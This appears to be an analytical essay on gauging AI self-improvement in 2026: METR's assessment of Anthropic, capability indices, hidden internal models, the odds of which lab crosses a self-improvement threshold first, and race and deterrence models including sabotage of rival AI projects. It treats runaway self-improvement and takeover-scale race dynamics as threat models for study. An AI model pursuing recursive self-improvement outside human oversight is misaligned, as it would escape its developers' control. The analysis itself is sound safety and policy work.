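More of the new flaws were minor, and the number that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly. The share of flaws credited to AI also varies widely, from at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL to 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's. Some of the increase may come from people spending much more money looking for flaws.

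Mathematics probably sped up too, though METR found this hard to measure. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July. The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, so METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, counting one that was half of a larger problem.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area that matters most for self-improvement. It followed seven records, including a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year. The lack of clear acceleration surprised METR because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

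This is some evidence against a large speedup in algorithmic research everywhere, but weak evidence about any one AI company. A company that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it private. Anthropic limited Fable 5's usefulness for building frontier models, so people entering public contests may get less help from it than the company's own researchers do.

Some of the contests may also reward improvements that have little overall effect, so an AI system could win many of them without speeding up the development of its successor very much. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, but this cut total training time by only 1 per cent.

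### What stays inside the companies

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR published its assessment, which covered internal models up to Model 4. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the released model is a version of the older Model 3, and that METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one.

Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and released Mythos 5.2 in November, two to three months later. If the company is improving by 28 points a year, that delay hides 5 to 7 points of progress. In September, only two points separated the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an outsider could easily rank the two companies in the wrong order, even with accurate scores for every released model.

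The delay can also change. If a company starts holding its models back for six months instead of three, its public progress will seem to slow down even if its internal progress is speeding up.

Analysts can also look for clues in spending figures. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. But the total includes the cost of serving customers. If two companies each report spending $10 billion, and one uses 5 per cent of it to run AI researchers while the other uses 25 per cent, the second has five times as much AI labour.

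An analyst who counted a company's chips and added up their raw computing power would also miss much of the growth in how many AI researchers the company could run. Epoch found that over a year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because agents depend on a chip's memory and on how fast chips communicate, as well as on raw computing power.

Outsiders also can't convert one company's published indicators into another's. Anthropic reports what share of its research Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed on tasks of different lengths.

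Small choices can distort comparisons with Anthropic's index, the AECI, although it imitates Epoch's and so seems easier to compare. Epoch fixes its scale by scoring the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Todd says he was told that Anthropic had mistakenly given 130 to a later version of Sonnet, which Epoch scores at 134.3. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a gap of 15.7 points to 20, and every gain on its index looks 27 per cent larger than on Epoch's. The error would not change METR's multiple of 1.9, because it stretches the gains in both periods equally. But anyone who compared Anthropic's yearly gain on its own index with OpenAI's on Epoch's would overrate Anthropic's progress.

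### Who is ahead

Which project leads depends on the test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Todd thinks coding by agents matters more for starting the feedback loop, which would favour Anthropic.

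The autumn's newer models didn't settle which project is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and self-improvement, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Epoch then gave both models real work from its own office, and neither met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The company with the best score may therefore not have the model that is best at AI research.

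Suppose an analyst nevertheless estimates when two projects will pass the self-sustaining threshold, with a median of 12 months from now for project A and 18 months for project B. Both estimates are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Project A's 90 per cent interval then runs from 5 to 27 months, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

The order is less uncertain than the dates, and how much less depends on whether the analyst's errors are related. B crosses first if its error brings it forward, relative to A, by more than the gap between the medians, which is ln(18 ÷ 12), or 0.405, on the log scale. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

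standard deviation of the difference = 0.5 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 0.71, so the gap is 0.57 standard deviations and B crosses first 28 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation falls to 0.39, the gap becomes 1.05 standard deviations, and B crosses first 15 per cent of the time.

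The errors are probably related, because nobody knows how strong the feedback has to be or how fast research gets harder. If the threshold is further away than the analyst thinks, both projects will take longer, and A will probably still reach it first. This shared ignorance adds much more uncertainty to the dates than to the order. If the analyst learned exactly where the threshold was, and this removed all the shared error, A's interval would narrow to between 8 and 19 months, but B would still have a 15 per cent chance of crossing first.

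Learning a hidden fact about one project, such as an unreleased model or a large internal budget, changes the analyst's estimate of which company will reach the threshold first, as well as the estimated dates. If the analyst knew everything about both companies except where the threshold was, they would be certain of the order, but A's interval would still run from 6 to 24 months.

A six-month gap between the medians is also a generous assumption. A lead of two ECI points amounts to less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. With medians of 12 and 14 months, B crosses first 35 per cent of the time, even if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Globaïa counts 12 times since March 2023 that the ECI record passed from one company to another, so leads have not lasted long.

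### Laboratories that cross together

Burtsev shows that several laboratories could cross the threshold to self-improvement together even if none would cross it alone, because they learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models. Anyone who asks which project will cross first is assuming that each one crosses alone.

Take two laboratories, each with a reproduction number of 0.7, which is too low for either to cross alone. Now suppose that each unit of improvement at one laboratory also produces 0.4 units at the other. If both start with one unit, each gets

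0.7 from its own work + 0.4 from the other's = 1.1

in the next cycle, then 1.21, then 1.33. The two of them are past the threshold as a pair, though an analyst who measured each one's internal feedback would conclude that both were well short of it.

If one laboratory improves by one unit more than the other, that extra unit adds 0.7 to its own improvement in the next cycle and 0.4 to the other's, so the gap falls to 0.3. In this example, the exchange that makes progress self-sustaining also stops either laboratory from staying ahead.

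The exchange has to go both ways. When both laboratories have the same internal feedback, the joint number is

0.7 + √(transfer from A to B × transfer from B to A)

If A learns nothing from B, the square root is zero and the joint number stays at 0.7, however much B copies A. Transfers of 0.8 and 0.1 raise it to 0.98, just below the threshold, and transfers of 0.8 and 0.2 bring it to 1.1 again.

Burtsev simulates three imaginary arrangements and compares how long each takes to get from his level for artificial general intelligence to his level for superintelligence. Laboratories that share a lot take 2.8 years, even though they put in a fifth less effort than usual. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years. Rival blocs that put in a fifth more effort, but share less and do so more slowly, take about 4.4 years. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the years aren't forecasts, and nobody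 has measured the transfer between real companies.

The result gives some support to Anthropic's argument for redacting METR's report, since publishing methods would increase the transfer. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing how strong each company's internal feedback is.

### How rivals respond to uncertainty

The value of a lead depends on how fast progress goes after the threshold. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that if a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the frontrunner will probably finish before anyone else starts, while a takeoff lasting years would leave time for several projects to go through it at the same time.

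How much a two-month lead matters depends on whether software progress is accelerating. If software doubles every four months, a project two months ahead is always half a doubling ahead. If returns to research are high enough that each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before (r = 3 in Eth and Davidson's terms), the leader completes its fifth doubling after 9.7 months, when its rival has completed fewer than three. Neither company knows which case it is in, so neither knows whether being two months behind is a minor or a severe disadvantage.

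Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that this uncertainty makes a race less dangerous. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each team considers a safe victory by the other as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead. If it led by 0.2 and chose a safety level of 0.5, for example, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

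If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that then adds 0.01 of safety makes its victory 2 per cent more likely to be safe, but its chance of winning falls by 2 per cent, so it gains nothing by changing. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Ignorance makes disaster less likely because neither team can see that the race is close.

The teams in this model know the odds, but real rivals may assume the worst. American physicists began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German project, which turned out to be far behind. A company that can't see its rival's internal AI systems might cut safety testing to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead. The model is a good reason to doubt that more information always makes a race safer, but not a reason to prefer secrecy.

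Governments can also stop a rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to dominate through AI, with methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that these threats will deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Jason Ross Arnold replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the plan depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its supporters allow.

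Arnold's objection looks stronger after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was imprecise even with the company's help. Spies who stole the same documents would have the same trouble interpreting them and would have no one to ask.

States could threaten to act when a rival builds a data centre above a certain size or hands all of its research over to AI, so they wouldn't have to detect when the rival crosses the self-improvement threshold. Data centres are easy to see, but their size is weak evidence about the feedback loop. Full automation of research is more relevant, but it happens inside the company, where rivals can't easily see it, and a project could cross the threshold before its research is fully automated.

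A state has to decide how sure it needs to be that a rival has crossed the threshold to self-improving AI before it attacks the rival's project. If it waits until it is 95 per cent sure, the rival may already have been past the threshold for a year or more. If it attacks at 20 per cent, and its estimates are accurate, four out of five of the projects it attacks will not have crossed. A rival that expects to be attacked whether or not it crosses has little reason to stop short of the threshold.
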